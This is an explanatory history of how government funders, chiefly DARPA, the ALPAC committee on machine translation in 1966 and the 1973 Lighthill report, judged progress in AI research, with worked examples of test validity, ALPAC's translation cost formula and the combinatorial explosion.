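# How government funders have measured AI progress and what went wrong

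## What does a government funder measure when it measures progress in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that builds systems to do things people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Governments have provided much of the money for it. In the United States, the Air Force and the Navy paid for some of the earliest programs in the 1950s, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (ARPA until 1972), provided most of the support from the 1960s through the 1990s. Each funder eventually had to decide whether the research was making progress. Officials convened committees, set dated targets, watched demonstrations, ran yearly competitions and sent robot vehicles across a desert. Each of these methods can produce a verdict of success or failure, but the verdicts are evidence for different things.

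### Why a funder needs a verdict

When a grant runs out, someone at the agency has to renew it, redirect it or stop it, and then defend the choice to their superiors. The evidence for that choice is harder to find for research than for trucks or office furniture. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, gives several reasons. Much of what research produces is knowledge and trained people, which are hard to value. Research often takes decades to lead to a product, so an official halfway through a programme has little evidence to judge it by. Some results are of little use until another technology catches up. The mathematics of hidden Markov models, a statistical method for working out the words behind a stretch of sound, took twenty years to reach general-purpose speech software for personal computers, which at first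 lacked the power to run it. Projects that miss their goals also sometimes produce useful results.

AI poses its own measurement problem because its goals are easy to state in ordinary language, such as "a machine that learns." The National Research Council points out that this makes performance hard to measure unless managers and researchers deliberately work out more specific goals.

A funder also has to decide whom to ask, and the people best able to judge the work mostly make their living from it. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Guston, 2000) describes the problem using principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegating a task to someone who knows more about it. A funder may be unable to tell which applicants are best (adverse selection), and may see too little of the work afterwards to know whether they are doing it properly (moral hazard). Insurers face the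 same problems and pay for medical examinations and fire investigators. In Guston's account, the US government mostly relied on trust for about three decades after the Second World War, expecting scientists to police themselves and basic research to lead to useful products.

Asking for opinions doesn't necessarily help a funder measure progress. ALPAC (1966), the committee that reviewed machine translation for its American funders, reported "strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the field's promise.

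AI researchers benefited while funders trusted them. At Project MAC, a DARPA-funded project on shared computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), roughly a third of a $2.3 million annual budget went to AI with few specific objectives. By the mid-1970s the agency's director, George Heilmeier, wanted more specific objectives. His list of questions for officials weighing a new programme, which Shortridge (2024) sets out in a video for DARPA, includes what the work will cost, who cares, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be.

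A funder could in principle avoid most of this by paying only for success. That works if someone can define success beforehand in terms that both sides can check. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), a guide for officials, makes this one of its basic tests and uses AI safety as an example of a goal that fails it. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose safety risks and still be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like. A funder in that position has to pay for attempts and judge them along the way.

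### The five instruments

In *expert review*, people who know a field judge proposals or results. They can assess work that no test yet covers, but they may be biased towards their favourite theories and sometimes their friends. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias, so a funder who brings in impartial outsiders may make worse decisions. Disagreement among reviewers is also not a reason to reject a proposal. Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, the Energy Department's research agency, where programme directors tend to favour proposals that divide the experts, and found no significant loss in short-term performance.

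A *milestone* is a stated result that a programme must reach by a stated date. It tells both sides when to pay, change course or stop, but someone has to choose the right result and date before the research is done. Clancy and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a 2007 American law that required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol, which already had a mature production process, met its schedule through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol still needed scientific advances and fell so far short that the regulator had to cut the required volumes repeatedly. Early AI programmes look more like cellulosic ethanol. According to the National Research Council, the goals of Strategic Computing, DARPA's large programme of the 1980s, required fundamental advances, whereas the Apollo moon programme had mainly drawn on established science.

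Milestones can be flexible. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that ARPA-E staff frequently changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

A *demonstration* shows what a system does with material that its builders chose or knew in advance. It can establish quickly and cheaply that something is possible, but it reveals almost nothing about how often the system would succeed on material that somebody else picked. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of how language-processing research changed, includes interviews with senior researchers about the early DARPA years. One summed up the performance metrics of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." A reaction like that gives a funder no way to rank two systems or to compare this year's results with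 last year's.

A *shared test* applies one task, one data set and one scoring rule to all competing systems, and keeps the test items hidden beforehand. It allows comparisons between systems and across years, but it rewards anything that raises the score, including tricks that work only on that task. DARPA adopted the method in the late 1980s, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces today's AI benchmarks to that decision. In the 1990s, a European panel's *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* criticised American tests of systems that extract facts from text or retrieve documents for rewarding such tricks. Shared tests are also expensive to run. According to *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)* (1996), the European Commission considered what an equivalent of the American programmes would cost and decided against it.

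Finally, a *field trial* tests a system in the setting where it will have to work. Of the five instruments, it comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but it is expensive, it tends to come late, and a failure seldom shows which part was at fault. DARPA's Grand Challenge, a field trial with a prize attached, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a set desert course. If a vehicle stops halfway, the cause might be its vision software or a fuel pump. Contractors on Strategic Computing had a similar problem, as some of their difficulties lay in the AI itself and some in fitting it into larger systems.

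### How a test can mislead

All five instruments depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychological testing, where the thing of interest, such as personality, cannot be observed directly. The ability to translate cannot be observed directly either.

Suppose a company has built a program that translates Russian into English. For the agency's visit the builders select 50 sentences, and the program translates 47 of them acceptably, or 94 per cent. The agency's own staff then draw 500 sentences at random from Russian scientific journals, and the program manages 200, or 40 per cent. The usual way to write such a score is as an average error:

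$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the program, $x_i$ is a test sentence, $y_i$ is a correct translation of it, and $\ell$ is 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for an acceptable one. The builders' test gives an error of 0.06 and the agency's gives 0.60. The agency wants to know the expected error, which is the average over all the sentences of that kind that the program might meet. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together allow the measured error to be used as an estimate of the expected error. The test items must be independent of the system, they must be drawn independently from the same population, and there must be enough of them. The journal sentences meet these conditions fairly well, and with 500 of them the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The builders picked their sentences by hand rather than at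 random, and if they tuned the program on those sentences, the sentences were not independent of it either. Using 5,000 sentences picked this way instead of 50 would not help.

So the builders' test was a *false positive*, an evaluation that reports an ability or progress that is absent or much narrower than claimed. A *false negative* is an evaluation that reports an ability or progress as absent when it is present. This would happen if the agency's analysts only wanted to know which articles deserved a proper human translation, but the examiner marked every sentence by the standard of a published book. The program would fail even though the analysts could have used it. A test can't be judged good or bad until someone has decided what it is for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematical ability, which means one thing to an engineer choosing a tool and another to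 a scientist comparing machines with people.

Pass marks can also hide progress. If the program handled 10 per cent of journal sentences last year and 40 per cent this year, but the contract requires 90 per cent, both years are officially recorded as failures.

Even when every system does badly on a test, the task may still be possible. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology contest in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out and every model did badly. They argue that before concluding such outcomes are unpredictable, one has to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data left out something important. An official who sees every speech recogniser fail should be about as careful before concluding that speech recognition is impossible.

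The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to find them out. A false positive tends to come to light when people try to use the system. A false negative can last, because the money stops and nobody runs the test again, unless some other sponsor carries on, as IBM did with speech recognition after DARPA withdrew in the 1970s. (For the government bodies that now test AI models for dangerous abilities, a false negative means a danger that the testers missed.)

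### Three questions in one

A government funder that asks whether AI is making progress is usually asking three questions at once: whether the system works now, whether the field is advancing, and whether the work is worth its cost to the agency.

The answers can differ for the same translation program. At 40 per cent it does not work, at least for anyone who has to rely on the output. If the score was 10 per cent a year earlier on the same sort of text, the field is moving fast. Whether the agency should go on paying depends on things that no test of the program can reveal, such as what human translators charge, how much Russian the agency needs to read, and whether somebody else would fund the research. ALPAC's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* notes that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years,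 more than its whole translation bill for one year. That comparison is relevant to value for money, but not to whether the programs were getting better.

The clearest example of the cost question on its own comes from computing in general. Whirlwind began in the 1940s as the computer for a Navy flight simulator at MIT, and its leader, Jay Forrester, expanded it into a project to build a fast general-purpose digital computer. According to the National Research Council, Forrester planned on two years and $875,000, but the estimate had reached almost $3 million by 1947, and by 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics research budget. That office doubted that the machine still served its mission of supporting computing for scientists and mathematicians, and planned to cut the annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. The Air Force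 wanted a computer for its air-defence system, SAGE, and kept the project going. The two services made opposite decisions about the same machine at about the same time, and both were reasonable. SAGE was largely obsolete for its purpose by the time the Air Force deployed it, but engineers had worked out much of real-time computing and magnetic memory on the two projects.

Some instruments suit these questions better than others. A field trial is good evidence of whether a system works now but poor evidence of whether the field is advancing, which a shared annual test measures much better. Neither can settle whether the work is worth its cost. Expert review can at least address that question, but the experts need to know the agency's needs and alternatives as well as they know AI. Confusing these questions makes some funding decisions hard to understand. In 1976, for example, DARPA refused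 to extend its speech understanding programme even though one system had come close to the targets and may have beaten them.

### The programmes and their budgets

The table covers the main American programmes and one British review. Two other national programmes began in the early 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey programme. The machine-translation total comes from the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the ALPAC report, and the prize-money figures come from Clancy and colleagues. The other figures come from the National Research Council.

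| Programme | Dates | Funder | Approximate budget | Instrument of judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation research | 1953–65 | Defense Department, National Science Foundation, CIA | $19.8 million | Expert review (ALPAC) | Government cut back |
| AI within Project MAC | 1960s | DARPA | A third of $2.3 million a year | Programme managers' opinion | Money continued; demands for tangible results grew after 1969 |
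| Speech Understanding Research | 1971–76 | DARPA | $3 million a year | Milestone, with a final test | No follow-on programme |
| Lighthill review of AI | 1973 | British research council | No single programme budget | Expert review by one outsider | Sceptical report; its effect in the US is in dispute |
| Strategic Computing | From 1983 | DARPA | $1 billion planned over ten years | Milestones and demonstrations | Contractors struggled with milestones; emphasis moved away from AI |
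| Speech recognition | 1984 to late 1990s | DARPA | Partly inside Strategic Computing | Yearly shared tests | Money continued; commercial products followed |
| Grand Challenge | 2005 | DARPA | $2 million prize | Field trial | A vehicle finished and won the prize |

These sums are less certain than they look. ALPAC gave the machine-translation total to the dollar ($19,806,696), but called it the best estimate available and warned that each sponsor had used its own criteria for what counted as machine translation. The Strategic Computing figure is planned spending, and its effect on the totals depends on whether the programme is counted as AI. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988 if it is counted, and from $57 million to $159 million if it is not. The National Research Council adds that budget categories for programmes of this sort are somewhat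 arbitrary and open to political influence.

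## How did the ALPAC committee judge machine translation in 1966?

By 1963 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been paying for machine translation research for about ten years, mostly to turn Russian scientific writing into English. They wanted outside advice on what to do next, and at their request the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), has only 34 pages of main text. Most of the evidence is in the twenty appendices, and some of it is weaker, or more favorable to machine translation, than a reader of the main text would expect.

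The committee relied on expert review, although it also ran its own tests. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The others included two linguists, a psychologist and a computer scientist. Researchers still active in machine translation gave evidence but were not members.

### Practical payoff or science

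ALPAC first decided what would count as success. It recognised two reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The work might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it might show clear promise of cutting costs soon, improving performance or meeting an operational need. The committee concluded that the agencies had mostly funded the research for the second, practical reason, and judged it on that basis.

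ALPAC thought that by far the most important result of the research was its effect on linguistics. For example, when researchers ran grammars on a computer, they found several possible structures for ordinary sentences that most linguists had considered unambiguous. This effect on linguistics would have been a strong point in the programme's favour by a scientific standard, but it hardly counted under the practical standard that was chosen.

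ALPAC also found little unmet need for translation. It wrote, "The problem is not to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation." The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation. Its cheapest supplier, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 part-time translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee also asked government information offices whether a lack of translators had limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly said yes, but seven of those nine blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people.

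The word "nonexistent" depends on ALPAC's definition of machine translation, which was going from source text to useful English without any human translation or editing. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division was already running a system that produced about 100,000 words a day, but it did not meet this definition because people corrected the output before readers saw it.

### The 1954 demonstration as a yardstick

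The agencies' hopes dated from a demonstration at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed English ones. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the joint IBM and Georgetown University system had a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules, and it translated just over 60 sentences that its builders had selected.

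Numerical codes in the dictionary entries determined which rule the program applied. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for instance, can belong to the word for "coal" or the word for "angle", so the dictionary listed both. A code on the stem made the program check the next item, the word's ending. The ending *-a* carried a code for the second English word, so the program printed "angle".

This worked because the builders knew in advance which sentences the system would translate. No dictionary entry had more than two English equivalents, and the rules checked only neighbouring items. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, but also forecast that computer translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years".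 The CIA then began to fund a full-scale project at Georgetown, initially with about $400,000 over three years.

In 1966 ALPAC printed passages from four newer systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system listed onions among the experimental plants as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets" and left dozens of words in Russian. ALPAC followed these passages with eleven sentences from the 1954 system, such as "TNT is prepared from coal", and invited readers to notice that the earlier output was more readable.

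Hutchins thinks this comparison of the 1954 system with four newer ones may be a major flaw in the committee's method. ALPAC did not mention that two of the newer systems were experimental prototypes. All four were translating text they had not been prepared for, while the 1954 system could handle only a narrow set of sentences that its builders had planned for. The Georgetown group studied the 1954 system's coding for a few months and then abandoned the approach, so it was not an early version of the later systems.

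The criticism is fair. ALPAC recognised that the 1954 sentences were "simple, or selected, text" and called such results "deceptively encouraging", but it made the mistake of using them as a baseline anyway. The two sets of samples are no evidence that the field went backwards in ten years, although anyone who reads them side by side will conclude that it did. To test this, someone would have had to run the 1954 system on the space biology article, and its vocabulary would have covered almost none of the words.

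### Carroll's experiment

ALPAC complained that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, tried to develop one. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) used six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Mashina i Mysl'* ("Machine and Thought"). One was a published human translation, two were quick human translations and three came from different computer programs.

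Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. Each sentence existed in six versions. He made six sets, each containing one version of every sentence, in shuffled order. Each rater worked through one set and so never saw the same sentence twice, and the shuffling kept raters from using the surrounding text to guess a sentence's meaning. Eighteen raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian. Another eighteen read Russian well and were mostly graduate students or teachers of the language. Three raters from each group took each set.

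Each rater first scored a sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text), timing the task with a stopwatch. Carroll had built the scale by sorting about 200 practice sentences into nine piles that seemed equally far apart in intelligibility and writing a description of each pile.

A translation can be clear and still be wrong, so Carroll also measured fidelity. After studying the translation, the rater looked at the original and scored how informative it was, meaning how much it added to what the translation had conveyed. Raters who didn't know Russian instead used a careful English version that two Harvard specialists had prepared. A higher score indicated a less faithful translation. A 1 meant that the original added nothing, and a 9 meant that it completely changed or reversed the meaning.

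The average intelligibility scores below, which Carroll gave in the appendix to ALPAC's report, are from the raters who did not know Russian. Each score averages 432 ratings.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick (A) | 8.21 |
| Human, quick (B) | 7.36 |
| Machine (A) | 5.72 |
| Machine (B) | 5.50 |
| Machine (C) | 4.73 |

All the human translations scored better than all the machine translations, by margins too large to attribute to chance. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study" but would then be fairly confident of it. The translations ranked in almost exactly the same order on informativeness, and raters took about twice as long to rate the machine sentences.

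Individual sentences overlapped more than the averages suggest. In one case the Russian meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation had "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which reads smoothly and is wrong. Raters without Russian gave it 8.33 for intelligibility, but on seeing the correct version they gave that 5.67 for informativeness. One of the programs produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which scored 7.00 and only 2.00. It is clumsier English and a better translation. (Another program offered the reader a choice between an "automatic" machine and a "slot mach." one.)

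The judges who read Russian agreed with one another less than the students did. They also rated all the translations slightly higher, probably because they could recognize the Russian behind the bad English. Carroll trusted the students more, partly because they resembled the people who would use translations. But he had picked the students for high verbal test scores and a background in science and had not screened the Russian readers for either, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference between the groups mattered.

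Carroll's test was the best evidence ALPAC had, and it is hard to fault as a measurement of how well the programs wrote English in the mid-1960s. DARPA's evaluators settled on a similar pair of measures, adequacy and fluency, in the tests that White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) describe. Carroll's test is weaker as a measurement of usefulness. He left out sentences with formulas or tables, though ALPAC noted elsewhere that scientists can sometimes get what they need from a foreign paper's equations, tables and figures. A score of 5 might also be good enough for an analyst who is only sorting articles.

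### Readers and editors

Two other studies tested the output in ways closer to how people would use it. Orr and Small, of the American Institutes for Research, gave readers the same Russian documents in three forms: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force system, and that output after a human editor had corrected it (postediting). ALPAC reported how the two machine versions compared with the human translation.

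| Version read | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, postedited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are real, but they didn't make the text useless. Oddly, editing in the earth sciences repaired most of the loss of accuracy but hardly any of the loss of comprehension, and ALPAC didn't explain why. The committee knew of two attempts to give raw output to working analysts. Neither had been satisfactory, so the Air Force had added editors.

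To test whether postediting saved labour, ALPAC had 23 translators translate one excerpt from *Mashina i Mysl'* and postedit a machine version of another. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight easier, six about the same, and one between "easier" and "the same". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both jobs, but the four fastest translators lost 34 per cent of their output when they switched to postediting, while the four slowest gained 37 per cent.

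ALPAC was more pessimistic in the main text, where it reported that postediting took as long as translation and quoted at length a translator who had found postediting a waste of time. Hutchins objects that the committee chose to stress the negative side of an inconclusive study.

ALPAC also thought the Air Force was paying too much for an inferior product. The postedited translations cost about $36 per thousand Russian words and took 109 days on average. The Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60 and promised 50 pages in 15 days. To compare quality, ALPAC asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank five documents from each source, and the Research Service's documents ranked higher.

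This comparison of quality is much weaker than Carroll's. One of the five Air Force documents was an unedited *human* draft, which six of the seven judges ranked last. Even with that draft included, the statistical test in the appendix could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The main text still calls the Research Service's translations "superior", though the case on price and speed was strong enough without that claim.

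### The cost of a reader's time

Raw output was cheap to produce, at about a third of the Research Service's price, so ALPAC had to ask whether the saving was worth the trouble it caused readers. Its answer was a small formula. The full cost of a translation is the cost of producing it plus the value of the time that people spend reading it. If $C$ is the production cost per thousand Russian words, $T$ the hours needed to read that much, $W$ the hourly cost of a reader and $N$ the number of readers, the total is $C+NWT$. With $H$ for human and $M$ for machine, the saving from using the machine is

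$$S=(C_H+NWT_H)-(C_M+NWT_M)=C_H-C_M-NW(T_M-T_H)$$

For human translation ALPAC used the Research Service's $21.60. The machine cost was $7.63, made up of $4.09 for typing in the Russian, $3.21 for the computer and $0.33 for printing. A reader cost $10 an hour. Reading took 0.08 hours for the human version and 0.16 for the machine's, because Carroll's raters had needed twice as long. With a single reader the machine saves $21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80, or $13.17. Each further reader takes away another 80 cents, and the saving reaches zero at

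$$N^*=\frac{C_H-C_M}{W(T_M-T_H)}=\frac{21.60-7.63}{10\times 0.08}\approx 17.5$$

So the machine was cheaper for up to 17 readers and human translation was cheaper from 18 upwards. Hutchins rounds this to 20. (ALPAC made a slip in working out the reader's pay, since $12,000 divided by 220 working days is $54.55 and not $60. Correcting it moves the break-even point to about 19.)

One agency told ALPAC that it prepared 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations. With 175 readers, machine translation loses about $126 per thousand words. The committee concluded that there were too few documents with a small readership to justify running a computer for them.

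The formula is sensible, and it includes the cost of readers' extra time, which a simple comparison of production costs would miss. But the conclusion depends heavily on two of the inputs, one of which is the doubled reading time. Carroll's raters timed themselves while both reading and scoring isolated sentences, whereas Orr and Small's readers were only 21 per cent slower on raw output. The break-even point rises from 17 readers to about 83 if that 21 per cent is the extra time, or to about 66 if it is the drop in speed. However, Orr and Small's readers also understood less, and the formula has no term for misunderstanding.

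The other input is the number of readers. People who are mailed a copy may not read it, and ALPAC knew this, since it recommended investigating whether people were reading the translations they received. The figure of 175 also fits badly with the imaginary agency that the committee used for its annual totals. That agency had 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian a day, which comes to 11 million words to translate a year only if no two analysts read the same document. With one reader per document, the formula shows that the machine would *save* the agency about $145,000 a year.

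The raw machine output was still not good. ALPAC thought it was unkind to readers and said that only a compelling economic argument could justify using it. But the economic argument against using it was much weaker than the evidence about its quality.

### The dispute over the verdict

ALPAC went beyond the systems it had examined and forecast "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Carroll's experiment could not support this forecast because it measured each program only once. Carroll suggested using the scale to follow later systems as they approached human quality, which would have given the agencies a measure of progress, but in 1966 there was no earlier score for comparison. ALPAC relied instead on opinion, notably that of Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT. Yngve agreed that the current systems served no useful purpose without postediting.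 He was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge they needed. His opinion gave the agencies a reason to doubt that success was near, but little help in deciding whether the field was progressing.

Hutchins's broadest complaint is that ALPAC considered only the American government's need to read Russian, and ignored other languages and the needs of commerce and industry. In ALPAC's defence, three American agencies had asked for advice about their own spending, and a plentiful supply of cheap Russian translators was highly relevant to that. But this supply was not evidence about the value of machine translation to anyone else. The public and other scientists nevertheless took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and substantial American funding for it stopped for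 some twenty years.

Hutchins also disputes the famous total of $20 million, and estimates that American research received $12–13 million. The total includes $59,000 for ALPAC itself, about $35,000 for conferences, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that people even at the time did not regard as directly related to machine translation. Together these come to less than $1.6 million. The rest of the difference comes from the Air Force's $9.6 million, up to two-thirds of which may have been spent on computer equipment. The lower figure would not have changed the argument much, because Hutchins agrees that the return on the money was poor.

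He agrees with the committee on the central point. He says the quality of the translations was "undoubtedly poor" and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. He also thinks it was right to call for better tools for human translators and more basic research on language.

### What ALPAC recommended

ALPAC did not advise the government to stop spending on language and computers. One of the two kinds of work it recommended was improving translation in general, including better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, fewer production delays and studies of computer aids for translators.

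ALPAC was especially impressed by a system at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. Translators there underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed a glossary for that text. In the agency's own trial, with four translators and four texts, people using ordinary dictionaries needed 66 per cent more time on average than people with the glossaries, who also made a third fewer errors. ALPAC rated the quality of such machine-aided translation "excellent" and estimated its cost without any actual cost figures, although it had asked for much more evidence about the systems it rejected.

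ALPAC's other recommendation was to support computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, as a science. It wanted people competent in modern linguistics to judge proposals on their scientific worth, not on any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. ALPAC had declined to judge the past decade's research by that standard.

Officials at the Academy worried that readers would miss this part and that the report, read in isolation, might end support for computational linguistics too. Before publication they asked Pierce for a separate statement of what the field needed. Pierce argued for work on a fairly large scale, because "small-scale experiments and work with miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive". He proposed four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million in total. By ALPAC's count, the agencies had been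 spending about $2 million a year on machine translation.

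## How did the Lighthill report judge British AI research in 1973?

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of science at British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh University had the country's largest AI group, led by Donald Michie, and wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. In September 1971 the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for "a considered appreciation" of the subject (quoted in *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers). Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluid flow, who had never worked on AI. His report was harsh, and British funding for basic AI research dried up soon after it came out.

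Flowers chose a single outsider instead of a committee like ALPAC because, as he wrote in a preface, he did not think he could "assemble a dispassionate body of experts". The London *Times* quoted this in an article that SIGART (1973), an American association of AI researchers, reprinted in its newsletter. Flowers had some grounds for worry, since Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, were both asking for costly hardware. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) also describes friction inside the Edinburgh department over administrative work and access to computers, which became so bad that the university considered moving one research group out. Martin Lam, a civil servant, defended the use of an outsider in *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* (Sparck Jones and Lam, 1990). He argued that somebody has to advise on public money, and that it should not be insiders arguing their own case.

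Lighthill spent about two months reading, talking to researchers and writing to them. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found the bill in the archives, for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. Lighthill describes *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) as a "highly personal view" by a lay person, and he leaves decisions on particular grants to the Council's committees. The Council published it the next year with four replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

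The published version of the Lighthill report leaves out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research. Its argument is about AI worldwide, so readers had to work out for themselves what it meant for Edinburgh.

### Three categories of research

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that replace people in particular jobs, such as reading print, recognising speech or assembling products. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, where researchers build models of the brain or mind and compare them with experimental data. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped.

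The B of category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" broadly, to cover machines with cameras and mechanical hands as well as programs that play chess, solve puzzles or hold a conversation, so long as they mimic a human ability without doing a useful job. Automation and brain science have little to do with each other, so he thought AI was a single subject only if category B connected them. He concluded that it did not, and that progress in category B had been even more disappointing than in the other two areas. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years, with one part joining engineering and the other joining psychology and biology.

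Much of this verdict follows from how Lighthill defined his categories. He counted any robot that does something useful as automation, which was category A, so category B could never have a practical success. Michie noticed that chess programs were in B while a robot that packs parcels was in A. DENDRAL, a program that infers a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements, was one of the field's best results, and Lighthill put it under automation. John McCarthy objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) that the work on DENDRAL had always had "a specifically AI character".

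Lighthill highly praised Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top in ordinary English and carry out orders to move them. He agreed that it met his definition of a robot and that it had succeeded, but he said its main contribution was to the psychology of language, which he placed in category C. Even Lam, looking back in 1990, found some merit in the complaint that the classification "mapped only too well on to the judgements".

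### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the *combinatorial explosion*. This is the very fast growth in the number of combinations a program may have to consider as its problem gets bigger. He gave no worked example, but a small one is easy to construct. Suppose a robot has to rearrange some blocks and can make any of 10 moves at each step. It has 10 possible first moves, 100 possible sequences of two moves and 1,000 of three. With $b$ choices at each step and a plan $d$ steps long, the number of sequences is

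$$N=b^d$$

The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at 1,000 sequences a second.

| Steps in the plan | Sequences, 10 choices | Time | Sequences, 3 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 243 | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days | 59,049 | 1 minute |
| 15 | $10^{15}$ | 32,000 years | 14 million | 4 hours |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 3 billion years | 3.5 billion | 40 days |

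A faster computer hardly helps, because with 10 choices at each step, a machine a thousand times as fast can plan only three steps further in the same time.

The usual remedy, shown in the columns for three choices, is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing which options a program looks at first or ignores. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the printed replies, gave the example of going to London first to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. If heuristics cut the robot's choices from ten to three, finding a ten-step plan takes a minute instead of four months. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially, and a heuristic may exclude the only move that works.

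Lighthill complained that people had to supply the heuristics that programs used. He wrote that programs did well only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem. A program that was good at blocks or chemistry therefore did little to help researchers build one that could solve problems in general.

### What served as evidence

Nobody tested any system for the report. ALPAC's evidence had weaknesses, but it did include Carroll's ratings of actual machine output.

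Some of Lighthill's evidence consisted of missed forecasts. Researchers had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with hopes that they were nowhere near fulfilling in 1972. Respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex and the author of the first reply, answered that wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had actually done. He was right about that, but a funder also has to decide whether to believe the next forecast, and the fate of the earlier ones is good evidence on that question. (The forecasts in Lighthill's letters were wrong too.)

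Sutherland also thought it unreasonable to expect a handful of scientists to match human intelligence in 25 years. The field was still small in 1990, when Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, estimated that her university had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI.

Lighthill also relied heavily on other people's opinions. He listed about fifty people whose writings, letters or conversation had helped him, and reported that most workers in AI and related fields confessed to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment". He did not say who had expressed this disappointment or how many had, so readers could not check the claim. Michie replied that Lighthill had read the work of McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans on the list but had not asked for their views. Sutherland thought a visit to MIT would soon dispel the idea that the leading researchers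 were disenchanted. Eleven American researchers also wrote to Flowers that the Edinburgh work was comparable with the leading American projects. These researchers had an interest in defending their field, but so few people knew it well that a survey of opinion needed to include them.

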